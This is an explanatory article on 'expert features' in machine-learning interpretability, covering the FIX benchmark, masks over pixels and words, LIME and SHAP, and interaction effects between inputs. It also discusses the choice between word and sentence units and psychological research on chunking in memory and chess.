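# Expert Features: Groups of Pixels or Words That Match How Specialists Reason

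## What is an expert feature?

An expert feature is a part of a machine-learning model's input that specialists in the relevant field recognise as one meaningful unit, such as the pixels that show the gallbladder in a photograph from an operation, or the apologetic words in a message. The term comes from research on explaining models' outputs, which is often done by identifying the parts of the input that mattered. This requires a way to divide the input into parts, and *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2025) proposed using expert features. FIX stands for "Features Interpretable to eXperts". The benchmark, a standard collection of test data with a scoring rule, measures how closely groups of pixels, words or measurements match the units that experts use.

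One example comes from gallbladder surgery. Surgeons in the United States perform more than 750,000 of these operations a year through small incisions, guided by a camera. They identify the vital structures around the site before making any irreversible cut, because the common serious mistake is injuring the bile duct. Nearly all such injuries come from misreading the camera image.

A 640 by 480 frame from the video has 307,200 pixels, the small coloured dots that make up a digital image. Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a model receives 921,600 numbers. A surgeon who looks at the same frame sees a liver, a gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle, the small area between the gallbladder's duct, the liver's main duct and the edge of the liver. The FIX collection has 1,015 surgical images in which every pixel is labelled as liver, gallbladder, hepatocystic triangle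 or background. The model's task is to mark where it is safe to operate and where it is not, which surgeons discuss in terms of organs rather than pixels. Jin and colleagues chose all six of their datasets because they have this kind of mismatch between the model's input and the terms experts use.

### Groups and masks

The mismatch matters because feature attribution, a popular family of explanation methods, gives each input feature a score for its importance to the model's prediction. In the surgical frame, every pixel gets a score. In a text, every token gets one, where a token is a word or word fragment that a language model processes as a single unit. Jin and colleagues object that these scores are only as interpretable as the features they attach to.

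Low-level features are the raw elements of an input as the model receives it, such as pixels, tokens or single readings in a time series. A group is any subset of them that someone treats as one unit. Jin and colleagues represent a group with a mask. If an input has *d* low-level features, a mask *g* ∈ {0,1}^*d* is a list of *d* zeros and ones, where the *i*-th entry is 1 if the *i*-th low-level feature belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't.

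For example, the message "Sorry, I broke it, my apologies" has six words, so *d* is 6 when words are the low-level features. Here are four of the possible masks.

| Group | Sorry | I | broke | it | my | apologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of apology | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First-person words | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First three words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sorry" alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

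The members of a group need not be adjacent. The words of apology, for example, are at opposite ends of the sentence. Groups may also overlap. In one of the benchmark's own examples, a Wikipedia editor apologises for a careless spelling correction, and the word "my" belongs both to a group of first-person words and to a group that pairs it with "apology".

Six words allow 2^6 = 64 masks. The surgical frame allows 2^307,200, a number with more than 92,000 digits, and almost all of these masks pick out a meaningless scatter of pixels. Since any such selection counts as a group, a useful definition has to specify which few groups are worth having.

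(What counts as "low-level" is partly a choice. For their text datasets Jin and colleagues took whole words as the elements, because they saw no clear sense in comparing a fragment of a word with a dictionary of polite words. For the surgical images a mask needs one entry per pixel and not three, since the annotators labelled pixels and not colour values. And models themselves soon leave pixels behind: the image encoder of Google's Gemma 3, one of two that Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, examined, turns a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 tokens, or one token for every 196 pixels.)

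### The definition and its two properties

When an input has very many elements, Jin and colleagues require two properties of an interpretable feature. The first, grouping, means that the feature combines related low-level features into something larger that an expert can understand more easily. The second, alignment, means that the group agrees with "domain experts' knowledge of the relevant task." A feature with both properties is an expert feature. The full set of gallbladder pixels in the surgical frame is a clear example.

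Some cases have only one of the properties. A square of 40 by 40 pixels, with 800 pixels on the liver and 800 on the background, has grouping without alignment. Its pixels form a group because they are neighbours, and software routinely cuts images into squares like this. But surgeons have no name for that square and don't use it to make decisions in the operating room.

The word "sorry" is the opposite case. Researchers who study politeness have compiled lexicons, lists of words sorted into categories that signal politeness or rudeness, and the English lexicon has "sorry" under apologising. An expert on politeness would accept the word at once as relevant to how polite a message is. It has alignment, but a single word doesn't group anything. (A single pixel of liver has neither property, which is roughly the trouble with explanations made of pixels.)

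The definition seems to allow a group of one, although Jin and colleagues' phrase "a grouping of related low-level features" suggests more than one. Mathematically, a mask with a single 1 is as legitimate as any other. They also describe one-word expert features for one of their datasets, which consists of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. In the appendix, an expert feature for these comments is a word that lies extremely close to one of the anchor points on a psychologist's map of emotions, whose two axes run from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited.

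It seems most sensible to treat a group of one, such as "sorry", as a limiting case. Grouping was meant to avoid elements too small to mean anything to an expert, and "sorry" is meaningful on its own. It is also a single element only because the text was divided into words, and would be a group of five if the text were divided into letters.

Jin and colleagues also leave the word "related" undefined. The pixels in the square patch are related by position, the words of apology by meaning, and the first three words of the message by order. If any relation counts, nearly every group that anyone describes meets the grouping requirement, and only alignment separates expert features from other groups. If the relation has to be one that experts care about, then grouping is already mostly a part of alignment. On either reading, the two properties are less independent than they look, and about the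 only requirement that grouping adds is that a feature have more than one member.

A feature's alignment depends on the task and differs from its usefulness to a model. Jin and colleagues give the example of "puppy". The word may appear more often in joyful Reddit comments than in others, so a method that selects informative words could pick it as a sign of joy. They consider this a spurious correlation, because people also write angry and sad comments about puppies. A model trained on the Reddit comments might still rely heavily on "puppy".

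Although expert features are meant to explain models, their definition doesn't refer to a model. The gallbladder is an expert feature of the surgical frame whether or not any model attends to it. An explanation could therefore be built entirely from expert features and still be wrong about what the model did.

### Other things called features

"Feature" has many meanings in machine learning, so readers from different parts of the field will understand "expert feature" differently. So far it has meant an element of the input or a group of elements.

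People who work with tables use "feature" to mean a column. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, describe a model that uses more than 400 hand-designed columns to give reports of possible child abuse a risk score from 1 to 20. The columns had readable names, but the social workers who used the scores still found the columns confusing. One could not see why missing birth dates for both parents should lower a child's risk score. Zytek and colleagues conclude that a readable feature may still not be "meaningful". They call a feature meaningful if users have reason to believe it is connected to the thing predicted, which is close to alignment.

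Zytek and colleagues also describe columns built much like expert features. For online courses, specialists combine the hours a student spent watching videos and the number of homework attempts into one column, "participation". An engineered column like this replaces the original values with one computed by the same formula for every student, whereas a mask keeps the original values and marks which of them belong together. But security analysts looking for infected computers got more use from the raw network logs than from the columns engineers had computed from them. Zytek and colleagues leave out images and text as different enough to need a separate discussion. Jin and colleagues provide much of that discussion, and adopt Zytek and colleagues' point that scores are only as interpretable as the features beneath them.

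The remaining use of "feature" is the one most likely to mislead readers of recent AI research. In mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, a feature is something inside the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things the word can mean there: a single neuron, a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, an element of the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, or a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour).

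"Feature" now most often means an element of a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder. In rough terms, a network represents what it is processing at each layer as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is a direction in the space of possible lists. The technique worked on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Even vocabulary that seems to match can mislead. For example, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) builds features from groups of neurons, not groups of pixels or words.

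An experiment by Ferrando and colleagues shows how much the two meanings differ. They trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of 8,192 directions on the part of a model that processes images. Then they showed the model a blank white picture, added one of the directions to its internal activity, and asked it to describe the picture. With one direction added, the model described a dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small dark berries. An internal feature can therefore be active even when the picture is blank, whereas a mask over the same picture could only select some white pixels.

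The two are connected, because a researcher can make a mask for any ordinary picture by recording where in the image a given direction is active. Ferrando and colleagues computed such masks as one way to check their descriptions. These masks may not match anything an expert would recognise, so a researcher has to check each picture.

### How a mask differs from a concept

Expert features are defined separately for each picture, which also distinguishes them from concepts, another common unit of explanation. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines a concept as a function *c*: 𝒳 → [0,1], where 𝒳 is the set of all possible inputs. For any image, the function returns a number for the degree to which the concept is present. For example, "has wheels" is a concept, and its presence may help explain why a network classifies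 a picture as a vehicle.

A concept therefore recurs across inputs, but each input needs its own mask. The mask for the gallbladder in one frame of the video is a list of 307,200 zeros and ones. A second later, the camera has moved and that mask is useless, so surgeons draw a new one for each frame under the same concept, "gallbladder".

Jin and colleagues are not strict about this. They model an expert feature as a mask, but in their appendix on politeness they call it a lexical category, such as the words of apology. A category like that is a list that applies to any message, so it behaves like a concept. Applying the category to one message produces the mask, as in the first row of the table above.

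Concepts can also capture properties that have no location, such as the overall tint of a photograph, which belongs to no particular group of pixels. Masks capture such properties poorly. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) extends attribution to variables that are not explicit in the data. *T-FIX* (2025), which deals with explanations written in sentences, notes that the FIX benchmark covers only explanations that consist of groups of input features.

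### Where the idea came from

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) already described the limitation in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced an explanation method called LIME. They pointed out that if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no list of image patches can explain what it is doing.

LIME starts from a distinction between the features a model uses and an "interpretable representation", which describes the same input in units a person can understand. For an image, these units are super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. LIME greys out random selections of patches, runs the model on each altered image, and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which patches are visible. Altered images closer to the original count for more in the fit. The explanation is the set of weights, one for each patch included in the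 sum.

In LIME's notation, the original input is *x* ∈ ℝ^*d* and its interpretable version is *x′* ∈ {0,1}^*d′*. The surgical frame, cut into 50 patches, would have *d* = 921,600 and *d′* = 50. Each entry of *x′* stands for a whole patch and records whether that patch is visible. The vector resembles a mask as Jin and colleagues use the term, but a mask has an entry for every pixel and records which pixels make up a single patch.

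LIME groups pixels in images, but unlike the later definition, it doesn't require the groups to align with how specialists reason. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted super-pixels from "any standard algorithm", which would group pixels by similarity without using anatomy. For text, they used single words. They recognised that interpretability depends on the audience, but their example contrasted machine-learning practitioners with laymen. It didn't cover surgeons, who are laymen about the model but experts on the image.

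A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked the question in general form, "What are the basic units of the explanation?" They called these units cognitive chunks, a term that alludes to research on human memory. The units might be raw features, prototypes (typical examples), or derived features with some meaning to the expert, such as "chair" for a collection of pixels or "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases. Anyone would recognise a chair, but recognising a group of diseases as neurological disorders takes training, and Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggested that a user's experience affects which chunks the user has. Together, these remarks cover both properties of an expert feature. But they were hypotheses, listed as factors that researchers might test in experiments with people, and the paper reported no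 such experiments.

Little of that testing followed, at least in the work that Zytek and colleagues surveyed. They collected 106 papers, published from 2015 onward, that used the phrase "interpretable feature" or an equivalent. Only 30 gave even a brief definition, and seven of those defined it as a feature that people had selected or engineered, or one resembling such features. Only one paper had measured interpretability by asking users. For each of their six datasets, Jin and colleagues worked with specialists in the field to write a function called ExpertAlign, which scores any proposed group from 0 to 1 for its agreement with expert knowledge. Researchers can use it to test a new way of dividing images or sentences into groups without consulting an expert each time.

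## Why does a single pixel or token explain so little?

Scores for single pixels or tokens make poor explanations for two reasons. First, a lone pixel or a fragment of a word usually means nothing to a person, however high its score. Second, when several inputs change the model's output only in combination, a list of separate scores can't describe their effect, even if the reader understands every item on the list. Grouping inputs can help with both problems, but a group may be meaningful to a reader without describing the model correctly, or the reverse.

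### What one element tells a reader

A dark red pixel from the surgical frame might show liver, blood or a shadow, and a surgeon would have to see the pixels around it to know which.

Text has the same problem because language models split unusual strings into pieces. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a blood pressure reading, 68/40, which tokenization often splits into several tokens. A nurse would recognize the full reading as an emergency, but an explanation that scores "68" and "40" as separate numbers leaves the nurse to put the reading back together.

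Whole words are easier to read, but a single word can still mislead. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares attribution methods on a negative film review that contains the phrase "very little positive". Some methods tended to pick out "positive" and miss the phrase, so a reader would see a positive word given as the reason for a negative verdict. In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a long, hard journey where the view at the top "made it worth it", and the praise comes from those four words together.

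Even a well-chosen word can be an incomplete explanation. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) shows a negative review in which a word-based method and a sentence-based method both find "worst". Only the sentence shows that the reviewer meant the worst villain, not the worst screenplay.

So far this is mostly a matter of presentation. A program could score every token, add up the scores within each word or sentence, and show the reader only the totals. That is often not enough, because an input's contribution to the output can depend on the other inputs.

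### Inputs that act together

Take the function *f*(*x*) = *x*₁·*x*₂, where each input is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is 1 if both inputs are present and 0 if either is missing.

Suppose an explanation gives the two inputs separate scores, *a* and *b*. If the scores are right, starting with neither input and adding one or both should change the output by the sum of the added inputs' scores. The table compares this prediction with the true change. It also shows the prediction from a single group that contains both inputs and has a score of 1. A group's score counts only when all of its members are present.

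| Inputs inserted | True change | Separate scores predict | One group predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | *a* | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | *b* | 0 |
| {1,2} | 1 | *a* + *b* | 1 |

The errors of the separate scores are |*a*|, |*b*| and |1 − *a* − *b*|. The three quantities inside the bars always add up to 1, so the total error is at least 1 for any choice of separate scores, while the group has no error.

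Standard scoring methods give different values for *a* and *b*. Inserting each input alone gives 0 and 0, as if neither mattered. Removing one input at a time from the pair gives 1 and 1, which adds up to twice the output. SHAP, a popular attribution method, averages the effect of adding a feature over the combinations of other features that might already be present, and gives ½ and ½.

The function (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 also gets scores of ½ and ½, and for it they are exactly right, because either input alone produces half the output. Two quite different models therefore get the same explanation. If the inputs were two drugs and the output was harm to the patient, a doctor would want to know which model was correct.

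The same thing happens in real sentences, such as "Her acting never fails to impress", an example from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025). Methods that score words one at a time give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", though neither word expresses praise on its own. The praise comes from the two words together. When Kang and colleagues hid "never", the model's prediction changed from positive to negative.

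The SPEX method looks for combinations of inputs that matter jointly, and it can handle inputs of about 1,000 elements. The researchers tested it by hiding random parts of each input 10,000 times and checking how well an explanation predicted the model's output. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score each element separately. The tests used film reviews and two collections of questions that require combining facts from a text. The researchers chose these datasets because the tasks depend on such combinations, so the gain may be smaller on tasks where words contribute more independently.

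### Insertion error and what groups can fix

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves general versions of the *x*₁·*x*₂ result for self-attributing neural networks, which make a prediction by adding up contributions, each computed from one subset of the input. These contributions are a faithful explanation by construction. But if separate contributions can't match the target, the model's predictions are worse and its explanation is poor.

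They measure the mismatch with insertion error. Let *t* be the target function, and let *x*_S be the input *x* with every feature outside the subset *S* set to zero. The model has groups G₁, G₂ and so on, with contributions α₁, α₂ and so on. Then:

InsErr(S) = | t(x_S) − t(0) − (sum of α_i over all groups G_i that lie wholly inside S) |

The total insertion error is the sum of the errors over all possible subsets *S*. The table above shows this calculation for two inputs and omits the empty subset, whose error is always zero. In a "per-feature" model, every group has exactly one member.

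Their Theorem 2.3 gives a lower bound on the total for any per-feature model when the target is a sum of two overlapping products. The features fall into three equal parts. One product multiplies everything in the first two parts, and the other multiplies everything in the last two. The smallest case is *x*₁·*x*₂ + *x*₂·*x*₃, whose output at (1,1,1) is 2. The best that separate scores can do here is a total error of 2, for example by giving all the credit to the shared input with scores of 0, 1 and 0. (For larger cases, You and colleagues write the search for the best scores as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which a related "dual" problem supplies lower bounds.)

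The theorem needs two products, although one was enough above, because insertion error has a weakness. If the target is a single product of a hundred inputs, then a hundred scores of zero are wrong only when every input is present, so the total insertion error is 1. An explanation that gives no input any importance therefore does about as well as possible. For single products, You and colleagues instead use deletion error, which removes features from the full input and penalizes the model for every group that loses a member.

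They then computed the bounds for 2 to 20 features, found that an exponential curve fitted well, and conjectured that the growth is exponential. When *d* is even, the smallest possible total deletion error on a single product of *d* inputs is the binomial coefficient "*d* choose *d*/2" minus 1, which is 1 for two inputs, 5 for four and 184,755 for twenty. By symmetry, the best scores can all be equal, and 2/*d* is an optimal value.

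These totals sound worse than they are, because the number of subsets also grows exponentially. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 subsets, so the average error per subset is about 0.18, compared with 0.25 for two inputs. The average shrinks much faster for the overlapping products. With eighteen inputs, setting every score to zero leaves a total insertion error of 128 over 262,144 subsets, or about 0.0005 per subset. You et al. conclude that per-feature models are "fundamentally incapable" of modelling high-dimensional data, but the growth curves don't support so strong a claim. Separate scores still can't reach zero error for these functions, and some of the error falls on cases a reader cares about, such as the full input.

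If the target is a polynomial with *m* terms, *m* groups of features are enough to reduce both the insertion error and the deletion error to zero (Theorem 2.4). The proof uses one group for each term, containing the features that the term multiplies, and sets the group's contribution to the value of that term. A missing feature makes the term zero, and the group counts only when all its members are present, so the predictions match on every subset of features.

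The groups must be able to overlap. For *x*₁·*x*₂ + *x*₂·*x*₃, the right groups are {1,2} and {2,3}, which share *x*₂. A partition puts every feature in exactly one group, so it can't contain both. Every partition of these three inputs leaves a total error of at least 2, which is no better than scoring each input separately. LIME's super-pixels are a partition, as are the words or sentences of a text.

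Any function of inputs that are either present or absent can be written as a polynomial, but with *d* inputs it may need as many as 2^*d* − 1 terms besides the constant, which is too many groups for anyone to read unless *d* is small. The theorem is therefore useful only if real models have few important terms. Kang and colleagues give some evidence that they do, since in their tests a few combinations, mostly of fewer than five elements, were enough to reconstruct the outputs well.

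None of this says anything about experts. The groups in the theorem match the terms of a function, and You and colleagues ask only that groups align with the "correlations in the data", by which they mean features that the target function multiplies together. Imagine a surgical model whose output depends on the product of one liver pixel and one pixel of the clock in the corner of the screen. The group with zero error is that pair of pixels, which no surgeon would recognise as a unit. On the other hand, a model might simply add up small contributions from each pixel of the gallbladder. Separate scores would describe that model perfectly, and a surgeon would still prefer to see the gallbladder as a whole. So the mathematics is an argument for grouping, the first of the two properties of an expert feature, and leaves alignment open. (You and colleagues also trained a model that learns its own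 groups, and checked separately whether people could interpret them.)

### Words against sentences

For text, researchers first tested larger units by comparing words with sentences. Rychener and colleagues worried that methods such as LIME, which remove random words to explain a text, often leave gibberish behind. If a classifier behaves strangely on sentences without verbs, an explanation based on such sentences describes that strange behaviour instead of the classifier's normal behaviour.

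They took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and removed either one random sentence or the same number of random words. They then compared how BERT, a language model from 2018, represented the texts before and after. The distance between the two sets of representations was 8.6 for removed words and 4.1 for removed sentences. (The measure was the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other.)

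Removing words also gives far more combinations to try than removing sentences. The passages averaged 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, which gives about 2.8 × 10^41 ways to remove words but about 34 ways to remove sentences. Twenty trials cover 58% of the sentence combinations and almost none of the word combinations.

Rychener and colleagues then tested their sentence-based method, GUTEK, on passages where one sentence was known to contain the answer to a question. They scored each method by intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the sentences it chose and the correct one by their union. On one of the two models tested, GUTEK scored 88.6 out of 100 with 10 trials per text. LIME, with its word scores added up by sentence, scored 37.7 with 10 trials and 58.0 with 100. However, the correct answer was always a sentence, so the test suited a method that works in sentences. Rychener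 and colleagues suggest that words may be better for short texts such as tweets, and paragraphs for very long ones.

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, tested whether sentence scores are more stable than token scores. They trained two copies of a BERT classifier on film reviews, identical except for their random starting values, and compared the top 25% of features in SHAP's explanations of each. The two top sets were identical for 53% of reviews when the features were sentences, and for none when they were tokens. This comparison exaggerates the difference in stability, because a review has few sentences but hundreds of tokens, and short lists are much more likely to match exactly. Across three datasets and four models, sentence scores were more stable in 8 of 12 cases, and token scores were more stable in the other four, which all used Wikipedia articles.

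They also asked paid online workers to classify texts with no highlights, with highlighted words or with highlighted sentences. The highlights marked about a tenth of each text. The workers' accuracy was as follows.

| Task | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive or negative? | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Is this Wikipedia article promotional or neutral? | 62% | 61% | 65% |

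Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences are significantly better for people than words, but neither of their comparisons met their own significance threshold. They had set it at 0.017 to allow for making several comparisons, and the *p*-values were 0.03 for the film reviews and 0.10 for the Wikipedia articles. On the film reviews, workers did best with no highlights. The study gives some reason to prefer sentences to words, but it doesn't show that either helps.

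They computed sentence scores both "indirectly", by adding up token scores, and "directly", by removing whole sentences and observing how the output changed. When they ran SHAP repeatedly on the same text, the direct scores varied less than token scores, while the indirect scores often varied more. Adding up token scores makes an explanation more readable, but only removing a whole sentence tests the combined effect of its words.

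### How researchers choose units now

Researchers still choose the unit of explanation largely by convention. In *DocXEval* (October 2026), Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods on four models that process the text of documents such as receipts and forms. One of the models also uses an image of the page. The researchers note that this field has no principled guidelines for choosing between tokens, words and lines, or between pixels and patches.

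They chose words for text and square patches for images, usually 16 by 16 pixels, for three reasons. Without this grouping, a page has hundreds of thousands of separate numbers to score. Methods that work at different levels of detail need common units for a fair comparison. People also find words and patches easier to interpret than word fragments and pixels. Only this last reason concerns the reader, and it applies better to words than to patches, which cut across logos and table cells.

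Saifullah and colleagues also divide a group's total score by its size, so that large groups don't look important merely because they are large. A word made of three tokens gets a third of its tokens' total score. This is sensible for comparing units of different sizes, but it changes what a score means. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ were two tokens of one word, SHAP's scores of ½ and ½ would give the word a score of ½, although removing the word would change the output by 1. DocXEval uses fixed units and doesn't compare them with alternatives. For future work, it suggests scoring blocks of text first, then the lines within them, then the words.

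In recent comparisons, how well each unit works depends on the method and the task. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces which earlier parts of a conversation led an AI agent to a given output. In a small test with 20 conversations, sentences worked better than words for a method that averages the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Those weights tend to be concentrated on punctuation and function words, and averaging over a sentence reduces theHIGH values' effect. For another method, which repeatedly samples parts of the context, words worked better but took much longer to compute.

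Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, studied a related problem, the citations language models give for their answers. They cut documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models answer questions and cite the chunks that supported each statement. They compared only statements that cited about the same amount of text. Neither single sentences nor the smallest chunks available ever gave the best citations. Chunks of 4 to 8 sentences were best in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and amount of text, and larger chunks were best in the other four.

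One cause is familiar from the single words above. A sentence that says who someone's father was may refer to that person only as "he", and the name is in the sentence before. (The scoring probably favours larger chunks a little as well, since a cited chunk counts as correct if it contains relevant information, and a longer chunk is more likely to.)

Smaller units can also be better. The tool CafGa lets people divide a text into any segments they like. In one example, a model had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences pointed to the right two sentences, but didn't show whether the model had taken into account that tartare was the only dish. The user then split off phrases such as "signature and only dish", which got high scores. The explanation's fidelity, which measures how well the scores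 predict changes in the output, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

Boyle and colleagues also asked four people who work with AI to compare explanations built on such hand-made segments with those from two automatic methods. The four preferred the hand-made ones in 64% of comparisons and the automatic ones in 28% and 8%. The study was tiny, and its judges were experts in machine learning, not in restaurants or any other subject of the texts. Still, the preferred segments had no fixed size, because people had cut the text where they thought the meaning changed.

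### When experts want the raw data

Larger features aren't always better, and the clearest evidence comes from people using models at work. Zytek and colleagues drew on projects in child welfare, online education, computer security, heart surgery and satellite monitoring. In all five fields, confusion about the features was a major obstacle to making the models useful.

The security analysts who preferred raw logs were looking for computers that contact an attacker through a constantly changing list of internet addresses. The model used summaries of each computer's activity, such as the number of failed requests or how random the requested addresses looked. But to decide whether a computer was infected, an analyst has to see the addresses themselves, which the summaries didn't include. Six clinicians with an average of 17.5 years of experience, who were using a model to predict complications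 after heart surgery, also found some aggregated features less clear than the original signals. For example, an average heart rate was less useful to them than the record of the patient's pulse.

In child welfare, by contrast, Zytek and colleagues suggest combining more of the features. Screeners faced too many numbers, and adding the referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one total could partly relieve the overload.

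Zytek and colleagues explain such differences by splitting "interpretable" into several properties, which they illustrate with a model that predicts a car's top speed. A feature named "x12" may be predictive, but it isn't readable. "Horsepower" is readable, understandable (it refers to a real quantity that people can reason about) and meaningful (people have reason to think it affects speed). "Quality", a score computed from other features, has all of these properties and is also an abstract concept of the kind people like to use. But it isn't trackable or simulatable, because a user can't trace it back to the raw data or recompute it. Combining values into one number can therefore add some of these properties and remove others. Which ones matter depends on the job. A screener with many cases may need a total, while an analyst who has to act on an alarm needs the evidence.

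These cases are stronger evidence against summaries than against groups. A mask over the pulse record would mark the stretch that mattered and still let the clinician see every reading. No one in these projects asked for a score on a single heartbeat or a single character of a log. For the security analysts, Zytek and colleagues describe the remaining difficulty as selecting the relevant parts of the logs, which means finding the right group.

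## Do people understand images in regions and text in phrases?

Jin and colleagues justify grouping by claiming that people understand complex data more easily in meaningful collections than in single pixels or words. They didn't test this claim on people. Psychologists have tested related claims since the 1950s, but they have mostly measured what people remember, notice or read quickly, and less often what they understand.

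### Chunks in memory

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, made famous the idea of a chunk, which is several elements that a person stores and handles as one unit. Short-term memory seemed to hold a roughly constant number of items, however much information each item contained. Miller had expected it to hold a fixed amount of information, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. People can repeat back about seven decimal digits, which carry about 3.3 bits each, or 23 bits in total. If 23 bits were the limit, people should manage only two or three random English words, at about 10 bits each, but 23 binary digits, at one bit each. They actually managed about five words and about nine binary digits.

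If so, people can remember more by packing more into each item. The digits 149217761945 are much easier to repeat as the dates 1492, 1776 and 1945 than as twelve separate items. Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught 20 people to group binary digits in this way. One scheme renamed each group of three digits as a number from 0 to 7, so that 101 became 5. After five or ten minutes of study, everyone could remember more binary digits, but the improvement was smaller than the larger groups should have allowed. Smith then practised the schemes himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits in a row. Miller concluded that the translation has to become almost automatic, because otherwise a person misses part of the next group while still working on the last one. A new way of grouping therefore helps much less than a familiar one.

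Later estimates are lower than Miller's seven. Cowan, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), put the limit at three to five chunks. The limit also varies with the material. Studies cited in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* found that people could hold four or five colours in mind, but only one or two shaded cubes. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* outlines a continuing dispute over whether memory has a fixed number of slots or a shared resource that leaves less for each item as more are added. On any of these estimates, a person can keep the few labelled structures of a surgical frame in mind, but not its pixels.

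### The chess experiments

A person's chunks depend on what the person has learned, and the classic evidence for this comes from chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters can rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds, though they don't consider more moves than weaker players. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner.

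Each player looked at a board for five seconds and then set up the pieces from memory on an empty board. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. The researchers made others by scattering the pieces from real positions at random. The table shows how many pieces the players placed correctly on the first attempt. The figures for random boards are estimates that Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, read from the original graph.

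| Player | Real positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | 2.0 |
| Strong amateur | about 8 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | about 4 | 3.0 |

The master therefore didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that a master recognises familiar patterns of pieces and remembers each pattern as one item.

To find these patterns, they timed the gaps between pieces as the players rebuilt the boards. They assumed that a player places the pieces of one chunk in quick succession and then pauses, and they treated a two-second gap as the boundary between chunks. Pieces in the same chunk tended to defend each other, stand next to each other, or share a colour and type. Pieces on opposite sides of a boundary mostly had these relations about as often as pieces picked at random. In middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the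 amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three kinds: chains of pawns, the standard defensive arrangement around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

One result didn't fit the theory. If everyone's memory holds the same number of chunks, the three players should have recalled equally many, but the master recalled 7.7 per middle-game position and the others 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures or fill in some pieces from general knowledge of the game. In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) later showed players up to five boards for five seconds each, and strong players again recalled more pieces than the original theory predicts.

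The result for random boards also needed correcting, because stronger players do remember them slightly better. Textbooks presented the original result as proof that experts lose their whole advantage on meaningless material, although each player had seen only two random middle-game boards in the memory test. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments of this kind, and the strongest group of players did better than the weakest in 12 of them. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength, went with about one more piece remembered on a random board and about five more on a real one. Gobet and Simon's explanation was that a shuffled board still contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will notice more of them.

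Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, looked for the same effect in music, programming, sports and other fields. Experts did better than novices on shuffled material in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. They take this as evidence against theories in which experts see only a whole, because shuffled material has no whole to see. Some of an expert's advantage seems to come from knowing many small units.

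All of this concerns memory, but someone reading an explanation can usually look at it again. Chase and Simon's other task was closer to that, because players copied a board they could look back at as often as they liked. They placed two or three pieces after each look, and these pieces had the same kinds of relations as those within chunks in the memory test. So people seem to take in a board in small groups even when they don't have to remember it for long. In this task, however, the master took in groups faster than the beginner did, but the groups were no larger.

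### Regions in images

For images, the closest thing to a chunk is a perceptual group, a set of visual elements that look as if they belong together. *Which brain mechanism cannot count beyond four?* (2001), a commentary on Cowan's work, defines a visual chunk this way. In the 1920s, Max Wertheimer and other Gestalt psychologists described what makes elements look like a group. Dots that are close together, have the same colour or move in the same direction tend to look like parts of one thing.

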